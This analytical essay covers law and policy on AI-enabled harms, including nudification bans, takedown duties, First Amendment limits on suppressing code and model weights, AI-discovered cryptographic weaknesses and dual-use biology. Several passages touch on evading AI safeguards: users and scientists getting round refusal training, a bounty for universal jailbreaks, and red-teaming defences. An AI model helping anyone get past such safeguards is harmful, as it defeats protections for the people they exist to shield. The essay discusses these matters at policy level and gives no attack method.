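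The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on these provisions, explains why existing law was not enough. Making or possessing the images was already a crime, but offenders could lawfully take an ordinary model, fine-tune it on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such material and has it removed, found one webpage linking to models of 128 named victims. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". That assurance is not in the Act, but the offence covers only tools made or adapted "for use" in creating abuse images, which excludes an ordinary image model.

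The EU put its ban into the AI Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the European Commission had not proposed one in November 2025. The member states added it to their negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament asked for a similar ban. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. According to Euronews (2026), companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover. National authorities can also take their products off the market.

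The official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) forbids companies to market an AI system whose purpose is to make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. The same ban applies to child abuse images, regardless of consent. It also covers a general system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, nobody needs to make significant technical changes to get them, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

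The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the preamble in which the EU legislators give their reasons, suggest safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its outputs. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned sexual images or make them sufficiently unlikely. When people get round the safeguards, the company should correct the problem as far as is reasonable for the way it released the model. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has a lighter duty after release than xAI has for Grok. If users had to retrain the model before it would make such images, the ban might not apply to the original developer at all.

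This ban deals with a case like Grok more directly than the British offence does, because it can apply to a general model with weak safeguards. But the preamble excludes realistic pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered, so the ban would not protect a woman whom Grok had put into a bikini, as happened on X. X's own rule against revealing clothes went further.

Opponents object that such bans also cover ordinary software, since a program that can change a model's clothes for a fashion shop can probably remove them too. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology, arguing that it is unconstitutional. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) has no sympathy for Musk or the apps but agrees with xAI that the law is far too broad.

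The European and British laws avoid much of this problem because their bans depend on a general tool's safeguards as well as its abilities. According to the EU preamble, the ban is also a proportionate limit on free expression because it applies only to realistic pictures of identifiable people who have not consented. Judging safeguards creates some uncertainty for developers, because a filter will sometimes fail and they cannot know in advance how many failures would make it inadequate. Both bans are too recent for anyone to have measured whether fewer tools are available.

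### People who create or request images

The EU ban does not cover someone who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a neighbour, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Private users are a matter for each country's criminal law.

In England and Wales, it has been a crime since 6 February 2026 to create a purported intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Richard Nelson LLP's *Sharing images without consent* notes that earlier law concentrated on sharing. Someone who asked Grok for a nude picture of a colleague would now commit an offence, but the change took effect about three weeks after X's restrictions and does not apply to requests made before 6 February.

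The American offence begins at a later stage than the British one. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explain in *TAKE IT DOWN Act* that the Act makes it a crime to "knowingly" publish an intimate image of someone without consent, whether the image is real or synthetic. A man who makes fake nude pictures of an adult neighbour and keeps them to himself does not break that law. The British offence protects the neighbour better in principle, but it makes private conduct a crime even if nobody else ever sees the picture.

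The police can act against users only if they find out about the images. People made their requests to Grok in public, from accounts that X could identify. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer leaves no such record, and the police will probably discover the picture only if it circulates or if they search the computer for another reason. The number of cases is also a problem, as it was with music file sharing. If even one per cent of CCDH's 3 million images were criminal, a single service would have produced 30,000 criminal images in less than two weeks.

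The creation offences can still affect what platforms do. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) sets out the ministers' plan to make creating and requesting these images priority offences under Britain's Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take active steps against them. The *Crime and Policing Act* will also let courts order convicted offenders to delete the images, and judges who decline to do so will have to give reasons. That power was not yet in force in August 2026.

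### The 48-hour removal duty

Most victims want the picture removed faster than a prosecution could manage. Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image, and any duplicates, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that the duty covers websites, apps and services where users post material, and that each violation can cost a platform $53,088. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this part of the Act and runs a website for complaints.

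The FTC sent reminders to Meta, TikTok, X and other large companies before the deadline. It began issuing warnings the day after the deadline, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). It wrote to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, but objected only that they had given victims no way to request the removal of images from their sites. The Act does not ban the tools, so a company could apparently comply by adding a request form and deleting images when victims complain, while continuing to sell new ones.

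In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which tells victims to complain if a platform has not acted after 48 hours. The FTC does not appear to have sued anyone under the Act yet, and nobody appears to have published removal times from before and after the deadline. The data should be easy to collect, because the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms give each request a number and send the victim updates, which would leave a record of every delay.

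Britain introduced its own 48-hour duty on 29 June 2026. It applies to search engines as well as platforms, and it covers copies that the company identifies as "substantially the same", so cropping the picture should not be enough to evade it. But both duties work one service at a time, so if somebody reposts the image on another site, the victim has to find it and make a new request.

Image hashing could reduce this work. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a picture and can use to recognise copies. The *Crime and Policing Act* provides for intimate images to be registered, and UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) lists hashing among the Act's measures. A hash will not help against a newly generated picture of the same woman, or against a foreign site that does not check for it.

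Requiring quick removal also makes mistakes and abuse more likely. A politician might call an embarrassing but lawful photograph an intimate image, or someone might falsely claim to be the person in a consensual picture that an adult performer posted. The American Act requires anyone requesting removal to state a good-faith belief that the image was published without consent. But it has no equivalent of the counter-notice in copyright law, which lets a user ask for removed material to be restored. Platforms therefore have a reason to delete images in doubtful cases, much as European hosts do under the Digital Services Act.

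British law handles this somewhat better. A platform need not remove a picture if it considers that the picture is not an intimate image, or that the request did not come from the person shown or someone acting for them. People reporting an image must give contact details and declare that they are acting in good faith. The Act also creates a fast complaints procedure, but only for people who have reported an image. Users whose lawful photographs are removed have no equally fast way to get them back. Adding one would cost little and would not keep a genuine victim's picture online during the first 48 hours.

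Copies sent in private messages are harder to remove. A service that uses end-to-end encryption cannot read what its users send, so it cannot search for copies after a request. The person in the picture is usually not in the group chat where it circulates and may never learn of it. Platforms could scan pictures on each user's phone before the user sends them, but that would expose everyone's private messages to inspection. Rules on tools and creation matter more for these copies because they apply before anyone sends the image.

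### Defences for safety testing

Developers cannot easily show that their safeguards work without trying to make the forbidden images, which could be a crime in Britain. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says that laws against making and possessing child abuse images had prevented developers from testing their models, so the authorities could act only after offenders had made and shared the images.

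The *Crime and Policing Act* lets a minister create a defence for people the government has authorised to test technology. Authorised testers could check whether someone has adapted a model to produce illegal images, or whether an ordinary model can be made to do so. The minister can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission. The defence protects nobody until the minister has made regulations.

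Requiring permission to test models could favour large companies over independent researchers, who often find faults that developers miss. But if testing were a defence even without permission, anyone the police caught with abuse images could claim to have been testing a model. It seems reasonable to require permission for tests involving child abuse images, provided the government gives reasons when it refuses and lets qualified outsiders apply.

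The new defence cannot apply to the ban on nudification tools. This may not matter much, because the ban does not punish possession, and a researcher who only types prompts into an existing model is not making or supplying a tool. A researcher who fine-tunes a model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed faces more legal risk. A court might accept that the modified model was for research rather than for making intimate images, but the researcher could not be sure of that beforehand.

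The EU preamble mentions "red-teaming" (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) as a legitimate reason to generate child abuse material. But it relies on defences in national law, so the same test could be lawful in one member state and a crime in another. Tests with images of adults are simpler under both the EU and the British rules, because a laboratory can use photographs of volunteers who consent.

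## Publication law: when a state may stop dangerous information

A fake sexual picture has almost no value to the public, so lawmakers gave up little by requiring platforms to remove it quickly. Technical information is harder to deal with because a description of a weapon, or of a flaw in a widely used code, can help both attackers and people who want to debate the weapon or fix the flaw. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press", and American courts have spent decades deciding how far it protects such material. They have barely begun to decide whether it protects a model's weights or the text it generates.

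### Orders that stop publication

In June 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American policy in Vietnam. An order that stops publication in advance is called a prior restraint. The Supreme Court refused to allow one, holding in a brief unsigned opinion that the government had not overcome the "heavy presumption" against prior restraints (*New York Times Co. v. United States*, 1971).

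The justices explained their votes separately. Potter Stewart would have allowed an order only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. William Brennan wanted proof of a danger as direct as a threat to a troopship at sea, and he rejected predictions of what "could" or "might" happen. Byron White believed publication would do substantial damage, but Congress had not authorised the order, and he doubted an order would achieve much when so many people already had copies. He also warned the newspapers that prosecutors could still charge them after publication.

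The law treats prosecution after publication very differently from a court order that suppresses an article, although the threat of prosecution can also silence an editor. A prosecutor has to convince a jury, and by then the public can read the article and judge whether it revealed a real danger or merely embarrassed an official. If a court suppresses the article, nobody outside the courtroom can make that judgement.

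The government had a stronger case in March 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. This time the government could rely on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts "all data" on the design of atomic weapons, whoever produced it, and lets the government ask for an injunction. Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted one in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* describes him first pleading in vain for the magazine to censor itself.

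Warren did not think the article would let anyone build a bomb in a basement, since building one also required heavy industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. If he wrongly stopped the article, somebody could correct the mistake later, but if he wrongly allowed it, the result might be nuclear war. This "disparity of risk" persuaded him. The weakness of his argument is that it applies to almost any information with a small chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and it relies on the kind of "might" that Brennan had rejected.

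Some of the secret information was already public. In June the magazine's lawyers showed that two government reports, one of which admittedly contained all three key ideas behind the bomb, had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library because of a declassification mistake. The Milwaukee Sentinel had sent a reporter into public libraries and printed what he found. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin kept the injunction anyway. Warren considered the newspaper articles speculative but Morland's article accurate and complete. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, complained in a recording kept by MPR (1979), Minnesota's public radio network, that he could not confirm or deny what others had published, which made it hard for him to explain the case to the public.

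The government dropped its case after other newspapers published the information, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, and the article appeared in November. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*.

An injunction binds the people it names and those who act with them, but anyone else who knows the information can still publish it. Suing to suppress a document also comes close to confirming it, so the lawsuit indicated to readers that Morland had got the design right. Warren himself noted that people trust an official confirmation more than a reporter's guess.

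A court that ordered a developer to withdraw an open-weight model would have the same difficulty with copies. Unlike Morland's article, model weights cannot be reconstructed from a few weeks of library research, so an order issued before the first download might hold for longer. After a leak, though, every copy is exact, and nobody has to wonder whether its contents are speculative.

AI also weakens the case for suppressing individual articles. The government argued in 1979 that facts from public sources could become dangerous once someone selected and combined them, and Warren agreed that Morland's skill in doing this mattered. A capable model can now do much of the selecting and combining on request.

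### Liability after publication

American law also gives publishers wide protection from liability, though less than from prior restraint. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of "revengeance" at a rally. The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it.

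The *Brandenburg* test suits a speech to an angry crowd better than a manual, because a manual can explain how to make a poison without urging anyone to do it, and a reader may use the instructions years later. In the case behind *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a contract killer had bought *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killing, and followed many of its instructions when he murdered three people. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin. To get an early ruling on the First Amendment, Paladin conceded that it had intended to help criminals and that the book had helped this one. The federal appeals court for Maryland and neighbouring states held that *Brandenburg* did not protect detailed assistance given with that intent, and it sent the case back for trial. Paladin later settled and stopped selling the book, but the text still circulates online.

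In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe. The book contained an honest mistake, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product under product liability law and that a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its authors are right. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which it considered products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product.

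| | Intent | Specificity | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brandenburg* | The speaker must aim to produce lawless action | The action must be imminent, but the speech need not explain how to do it | The speech must be likely to produce the action |
| *Rice* | The publisher wanted to help criminals; knowing that some readers might misuse a book is probably not enough | Detailed instructions for a crime, as opposed to general approval of it | The book helped the killer, as Paladin conceded |
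| *Winter* | The publisher made no deliberate error | A false statement in a general reference book; a technical chart could be treated differently | Relying on the book and being injured did not make the publisher liable |

Few AI developers would be liable under *Rice*. A company that trains its model to refuse requests for murder plans is plainly not trying to help murderers, even if some users get around the refusals. Someone who sells a model as a tool for writing ransomware is much closer to Paladin. *Winter* is harder to apply, because a chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom could count as either a bad reference book or a faulty instrument. The EU's product liability rules leave much the same question open.

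### When computer code is speech

In the 1990s, US export rules treated encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials told him he needed one for the program, for a set of instructions in English and for his academic paper. They withdrew the claim about the paper after he sued.

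Two of the three judges in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) sided with Bernstein. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. A computer cannot run source code until another program has translated it into object code. The two judges also found that the export licensing scheme gave officials almost unlimited discretion. Officials could refuse any export that seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, there was no deadline once a case had gone to the President, and no court could review a refusal.

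*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its reputation among programmers suggests. The majority stressed that it had not held that all software is expressive, and it offered no opinion on object code. A few months later, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place, so the opinion binds no court.

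Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website, which federal export rules restricted. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, went further and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The decision still binds courts in those states. But a rule aimed at what the code does has to pass only "intermediate scrutiny", which means it must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restrict no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard. In 2001 another appeals court applied the same standard to a program that unlocked DVDs and upheld an order against posting it.

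The latest appeals ruling gives programmers less protection. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to send unlicensed people files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, argued that all code is speech. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. It said courts should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and why. The company lost because it had not explained what its files did or expressed.

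The court refused a rehearing in April, as Knapp reported in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (2026). In June the plaintiffs filed an *Application for Extension* (2026) with the Supreme Court, which has never decided when code counts as speech.

### Papers, code, weights and outputs

A paper about a model has the strongest protection. A government would have to prove something like the immediate and irreparable damage Stewart described to stop its publication, even if the paper explained how to remove the model's safeguards. That is one reason US officials asked journals to redact two influenza papers in 2011 instead of ordering them to.

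A model's source code has only slightly weaker First Amendment protection. Researchers read training code to learn how a model works, so it fits the reasoning in both *Bernstein* and *Junger*, and it would probably satisfy the Third Circuit if its author explained that use. A narrow law against spreading working ransomware would have a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge, because it targets what the program does to other people's computers.

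Weights are much harder to classify. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they are instructions to a machine. A model may have billions of them, and even a skilled engineer learns nothing by reading the list. Researchers can learn about a model by examining its weights, but handing someone a padlock may also be the best way to teach them how it works. Rozenshtein takes this example from the law professor Orin Kerr to argue that an object does not become speech because people can learn from it.

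The Center for Democracy and Technology told the US government that the First Amendment might require it to tailor any rules on open models (CDT 2024). One argument for protection is that a scientist who sends weights to a colleague so the colleague can test a claim about them is communicating something. The Third Circuit's questions about purpose and recipient leave room for that argument. A ban could also restrict what users say. Rozenshtein accepts that a state could not ban the sale of a video game merely because its object code is not speech, and that the same reasoning might protect people who want to use a model, but he replies that most people can use a hosted one. A hosted model is not always a full substitute, though, because its provider can read a novelist's drafts or refuse to help with a violent scene.

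The better view is probably that weights are not speech in themselves, but that a ban on publishing them can restrict speech and should have to pass intermediate scrutiny when it does. A rule limited to models with demonstrated, serious dangers could meet that standard. Requiring a licence for every set of weights, with no criteria or deadline for decisions, would repeat the faults the judges found in *Bernstein*.

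Text written by a model may not be anyone's speech. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Salib argues that nobody communicates when a model produces an answer. The model has no constitutional rights, the developer did not choose the words and usually never sees them, and the user asked a question without knowing the answer. Salib would put outputs into less protected categories, which would give lawmakers considerable but limited freedom to write safety rules. The Character.AI case ended without resolving whether model outputs are protected speech.

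The usual argument for protecting AI outputs is that the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing for communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so it did not matter whether the foreign senders had any. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (Barthold, 2026) applies this principle to chatbots and argues that the public has a constitutional right to receive their answers. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) also concludes that many outputs are protected.

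The listener's argument is persuasive for most conversations. If outputs had no protection, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, and citizens would lose those answers even though no human had written them. The argument is much less persuasive when an agent sends a command to a server, because the agent is operating a machine and no person need ever read the command. Protection would not make every answer lawful. Courts could still hear claims for fraud and defamation, and someone who supplied instructions for a crime could still be liable if they had the kind of intent that Paladin conceded.

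### Withholding by agreement

Some information is dangerous even though no court would stop its publication. Cryptographers have twice tried to limit the danger by agreement. In the late 1970s university researchers began publishing strong encryption methods, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that its targets would use them. At the agency's request, the American Council on Education set up a study group, which recommended in 1981 that authors voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, an advisory committee could consider disputes, and the author could still refuse to make the changes.

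George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented. The government had briefly placed a secrecy order on his encryption invention in 1978. Some researchers sent in their papers and others did not. The scheme could delay only authors who cooperated, and civilian cryptography kept growing.

In 2026 the danger was instead that AI models had found ways to weaken codes people already relied on. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate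 threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

The government would have struggled to achieve this with a court order. It had to learn of the discoveries before it could ask a court to suppress them, and it learned of them from the companies. It would then have had to prove immediate damage, but the companies and officials both said there was no immediate threat. No statute seems to restrict privately discovered mathematics in the way the Atomic Energy Act restricts bomb designs. A lawsuit might also have revealed which codes were weak. The companies could also do more than stay silent, and they say they are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping customers develop similar attacks.

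Withholding gives people time to replace the weak codes, but it cannot stop another laboratory from finding the same flaws. Two companies had already found them independently, and they acknowledge in their statement that American labs are not the only ones doing such research.

The main weakness of the arrangement is that few people can check it. When researchers publish an attack, others can test it. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can verify a complete attack by running the code to see whether it recovers the secret keys. Subtler results may need a formal proof and experts to confirm that it proves the right thing. Green was discussing two attacks that Anthropic published in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither affected systems in use, so publishing them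 carried much less risk.

The week before the joint statement showed the value of outside checking. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption on the Monday, and independent cryptographers judged it impractical. On the Wednesday, the NSA called for faster upgrades because of private disclosures from AI companies. Outsiders could not examine those disclosures, even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, and the price of Bitcoin fell sharply.

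Government officials can ask for more detail, but they are not neutral. An agency that intercepts communications may benefit if other countries keep using a weak code. The companies also have interests, since publicizing a frightening discovery advertises a model's abilities and keeping it quiet avoids awkward questions. They also depend on the government's goodwill. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court struck down a Rhode Island scheme in which a commission "advised" distributors not to sell certain books and hinted at prosecution. Nothing suggests that officials threatened Anthropic or OpenAI. But Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, linked responsible conduct by AI companies to commitments they had made in a White House accord. A company might find it difficult to publish against the government's wishes.

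A few independent cryptographers with access to the methods could confirm that the danger is real and that secrecy is still helping. The companies' statement gives no date for publication. They could set one tied to the replacement of the weak codes, and commit to publishing after it unless those reviewers agree to a delay.

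## Dual-use biology: research funding, data and DNA orders

Biologists argued about withholding results long before AI companies did. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led an American team, had written a paper on similar work. Scientists call such work dual-use research because it might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early or help someone create one. Governments now must decide how rules for this research should treat AI models that can design biological agents or guide a beginner through laboratory work.

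### Two influenza papers

Because a prior restraint was so hard to obtain, American officials relied on persuasion. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against publishing the two H5N1 papers in full. Both scientists agreed to submit versions without the details. According to CIDRAP News' *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*, a redacted paper no longer counted as full sharing of the data, so the request, though milder than a ban, brought the papers under US and Dutch export licensing law.

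The board heard revised reports from the researchers and reversed itself on 30 March 2012, endorsing Fouchier's paper by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government still wanted an export licence. Its health minister had told parliament on 7 March that one was needed to send the detailed information outside the EU, as CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported.

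The EU's export rules exempt fundamental research, and Fouchier said his work was fundamental. At other times he had described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines, which sounds more like applied research. He at first resisted applying for an export licence, but later did. Without one, he risked up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The government granted the licence four weeks after the American board's vote, and *Science* printed the paper in June.

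The Erasmus Medical Center then sued to overturn the principle that scientists need an export licence to publish. A district court sided with the government in September 2013. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds, because Fouchier had already received a licence and there was nothing left to decide. Whether the research counted as fundamental remained unresolved. Koos van der Bruggen, who had helped to develop a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, concluded that a scientist who wants a ruling on that question has to sue before applying for a licence. Few scientists would delay a paper for years to do that.

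The American and Dutch interventions both came late. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had agreed to fund the research years earlier, and Fouchier had already announced his main result in Malta. Nobody accused him of breaking a laboratory rule. It was also unclear whether the Dutch rule covered a conference talk or an email to a colleague. Van der Bruggen and other advisers recommended assessing such projects when a scientist applies for funding, with help from a permanent commission. The Dutch government rejected the commission in 2014.

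### The American policy of July 2026

On 20 July 2026, the White House issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which is meant to stop the riskiest experiments before there are any results to publish. It prohibits federal funding for two categories of work. One is "dangerous gain-of-function research", which could do serious damage to society and either seeks to make a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways or has a substantial risk of doing so. The list includes making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, so Fouchier's experiments would probably count.

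The other category is "international research of concern". Agencies may not fund life sciences research in a country of concern, or research abroad by an institution or individual of concern. They may fund other risky research abroad only after assessing the threat and the foreign institution's ability to supervise the work.

Before applying for a federal grant to study an animal virus, a biologist at an American university must decide whether the project is or could become dangerous gain-of-function research, and attest to the answer in writing. A university official certifies that the application is accurate. If the answer might be yes, the biologist and a university committee of at least five qualified people must first weigh the risks and benefits.

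If the agency is considering the grant, the biologist and the committee write a fuller assessment and a plan for changing the experiments so that they stay outside the prohibited category. A single independent review body for the whole government then makes a recommendation, within 90 days "to the extent practicable". The body decides whether the project is safely outside that category, not whether a dangerous experiment is worth the risk. The agency may fund only projects that are safely outside it.

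The university committee checks the project at least once a year after the grant begins. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the biologist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

A biologist could avoid most of this by attesting that the project carries no such risk. The review body may therefore audit a random sample of up to 25 per cent of negative attestations each year, but there is no minimum, so audits could be rare. But a violation can end a researcher's current grants and bar them from federal life sciences funding for up to five years, and the agency may also count it against the university. Recipients must also accept that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay them, which exposes them to claims under the law against defrauding the government.

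The policy provides some accountability by requiring the review body to name its members and publish an annual report on its recommendations. But it gives rejected applicants no appeal, and much depends on judgements about "substantial risk". Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. An earlier suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous work continues until the guidance and the review system are in place, so any delay by officials also delays the research.

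### Private money and computer models

The prohibition applies only to federally funded research. A university that receives federal life sciences money must still check all its research and report privately funded work of this kind once a year. The policy only "strongly" encourages companies with no federal funding to set up similar oversight, and warns that failing to do so may affect future grants and contracts. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would require a new statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) finds no overarching federal biosafety law with enforceable penalties, apart from a programme that covers only certain agents and toxins.

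The policy's other gap is computer-based research. The policy applies when a scientist plans to make a dangerous agent that a model has designed. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including building models and using them to design new forms of biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of officials will monitor developments in this area instead. A federally funded laboratory could therefore train a model that designs viruses and publish its weights without breaking the prohibition, and people with no federal grant could then use it.

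The exemption is defensible because a design alone cannot infect anyone, many AI-generated designs may not work, and the same methods help scientists develop drugs. But it is safe only if something else prevents a dangerous user from turning a design into an organism. Lawmakers could restrict the data used to train models, require safeguards in the models, or control the supply of DNA.

### Restricting new data

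Laboratory measurements of viruses are expensive and require expertise, while computing power is becoming easier to get. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes controlling a narrow class of new data before AI developers can obtain it. The paper cites evidence that models trained without certain viral data perform worse on tasks involving those viruses.

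Their proposal has five "Biosecurity Data Levels". The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data, which would stay open to everyone. The next covers general data on viruses that infect people, animals or plants. Scientists could use it through accounts that record what they download. Higher levels cover data that would teach a model how viruses infect new hosts, evade immunity or become more dangerous. Users would have to prove their identity, then get approval for each use, and at the top level pass a screening beforehand.

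At the two highest levels, scientists would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and reviewers would check the results before release. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records in a similar way, but nobody has used such a system for very large AI training runs.

This scheme is not yet mandatory, though some developers voluntarily leave viral data out of training. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would also apply to privately funded scientists. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review each classification by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. These protections are meant to address complaints about the NIH, whose committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data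 and whose decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal. The July policy would be fairer if it included these protections.

The scheme's main weakness is that it covers only new data. Developers could still train on everything already public, and a laboratory abroad could publish data that an American one would have to restrict. Some models predict how well a virus will function from its genetic sequence alone. If these models keep improving, restricting more detailed measurements will achieve less, and Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise the levels. They would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, since doctors and vaccine makers would need the data quickly.

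### Safeguards in models

Developers can extend their refusal training and filters to biology, and test what a model can do before they release it. These steps are largely voluntary at the US federal level because Congress has not given any agency broad authority over AI. OpenAI published a framework for assessing biological and other risks in May 2026. The Congressional Research Service reports that the company also offers up to $50,000 to people who find a general method of getting round ChatGPT's biological safeguards (a "universal jailbreak").

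In September, Anthropic reported that working scientists had circumvented the safeguards on its models, including limits on access from certain regions. It did not assert that they meant any harm. Skilled users can evidently get past safeguards, and some of them may only want help with legitimate research. Users who fail to get past them can turn to an open-weight model or a specialised biological design tool.

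The value of these safeguards also depends on how much the models would help someone without training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this in a Massachusetts laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the developers' safety filters were off.

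The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a participant belonged to. The main measure was success in all three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) achieved this, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

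The models may still have helped, despite this null result. The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), although that gap could also be due to chance. The group got further through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers also analysed all the tasks together and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

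The trial was also too small for tasks this hard. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models for beginners like these, but weak evidence against a modest one.

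The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. The models it tested often gave participants the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a better model might not make those mistakes. But both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, probably because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone. Improving the models' written advice may do little to help people learn technique, unless developers also find better ways to demonstrate it. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, so people with more practice might have got more help from the same models.

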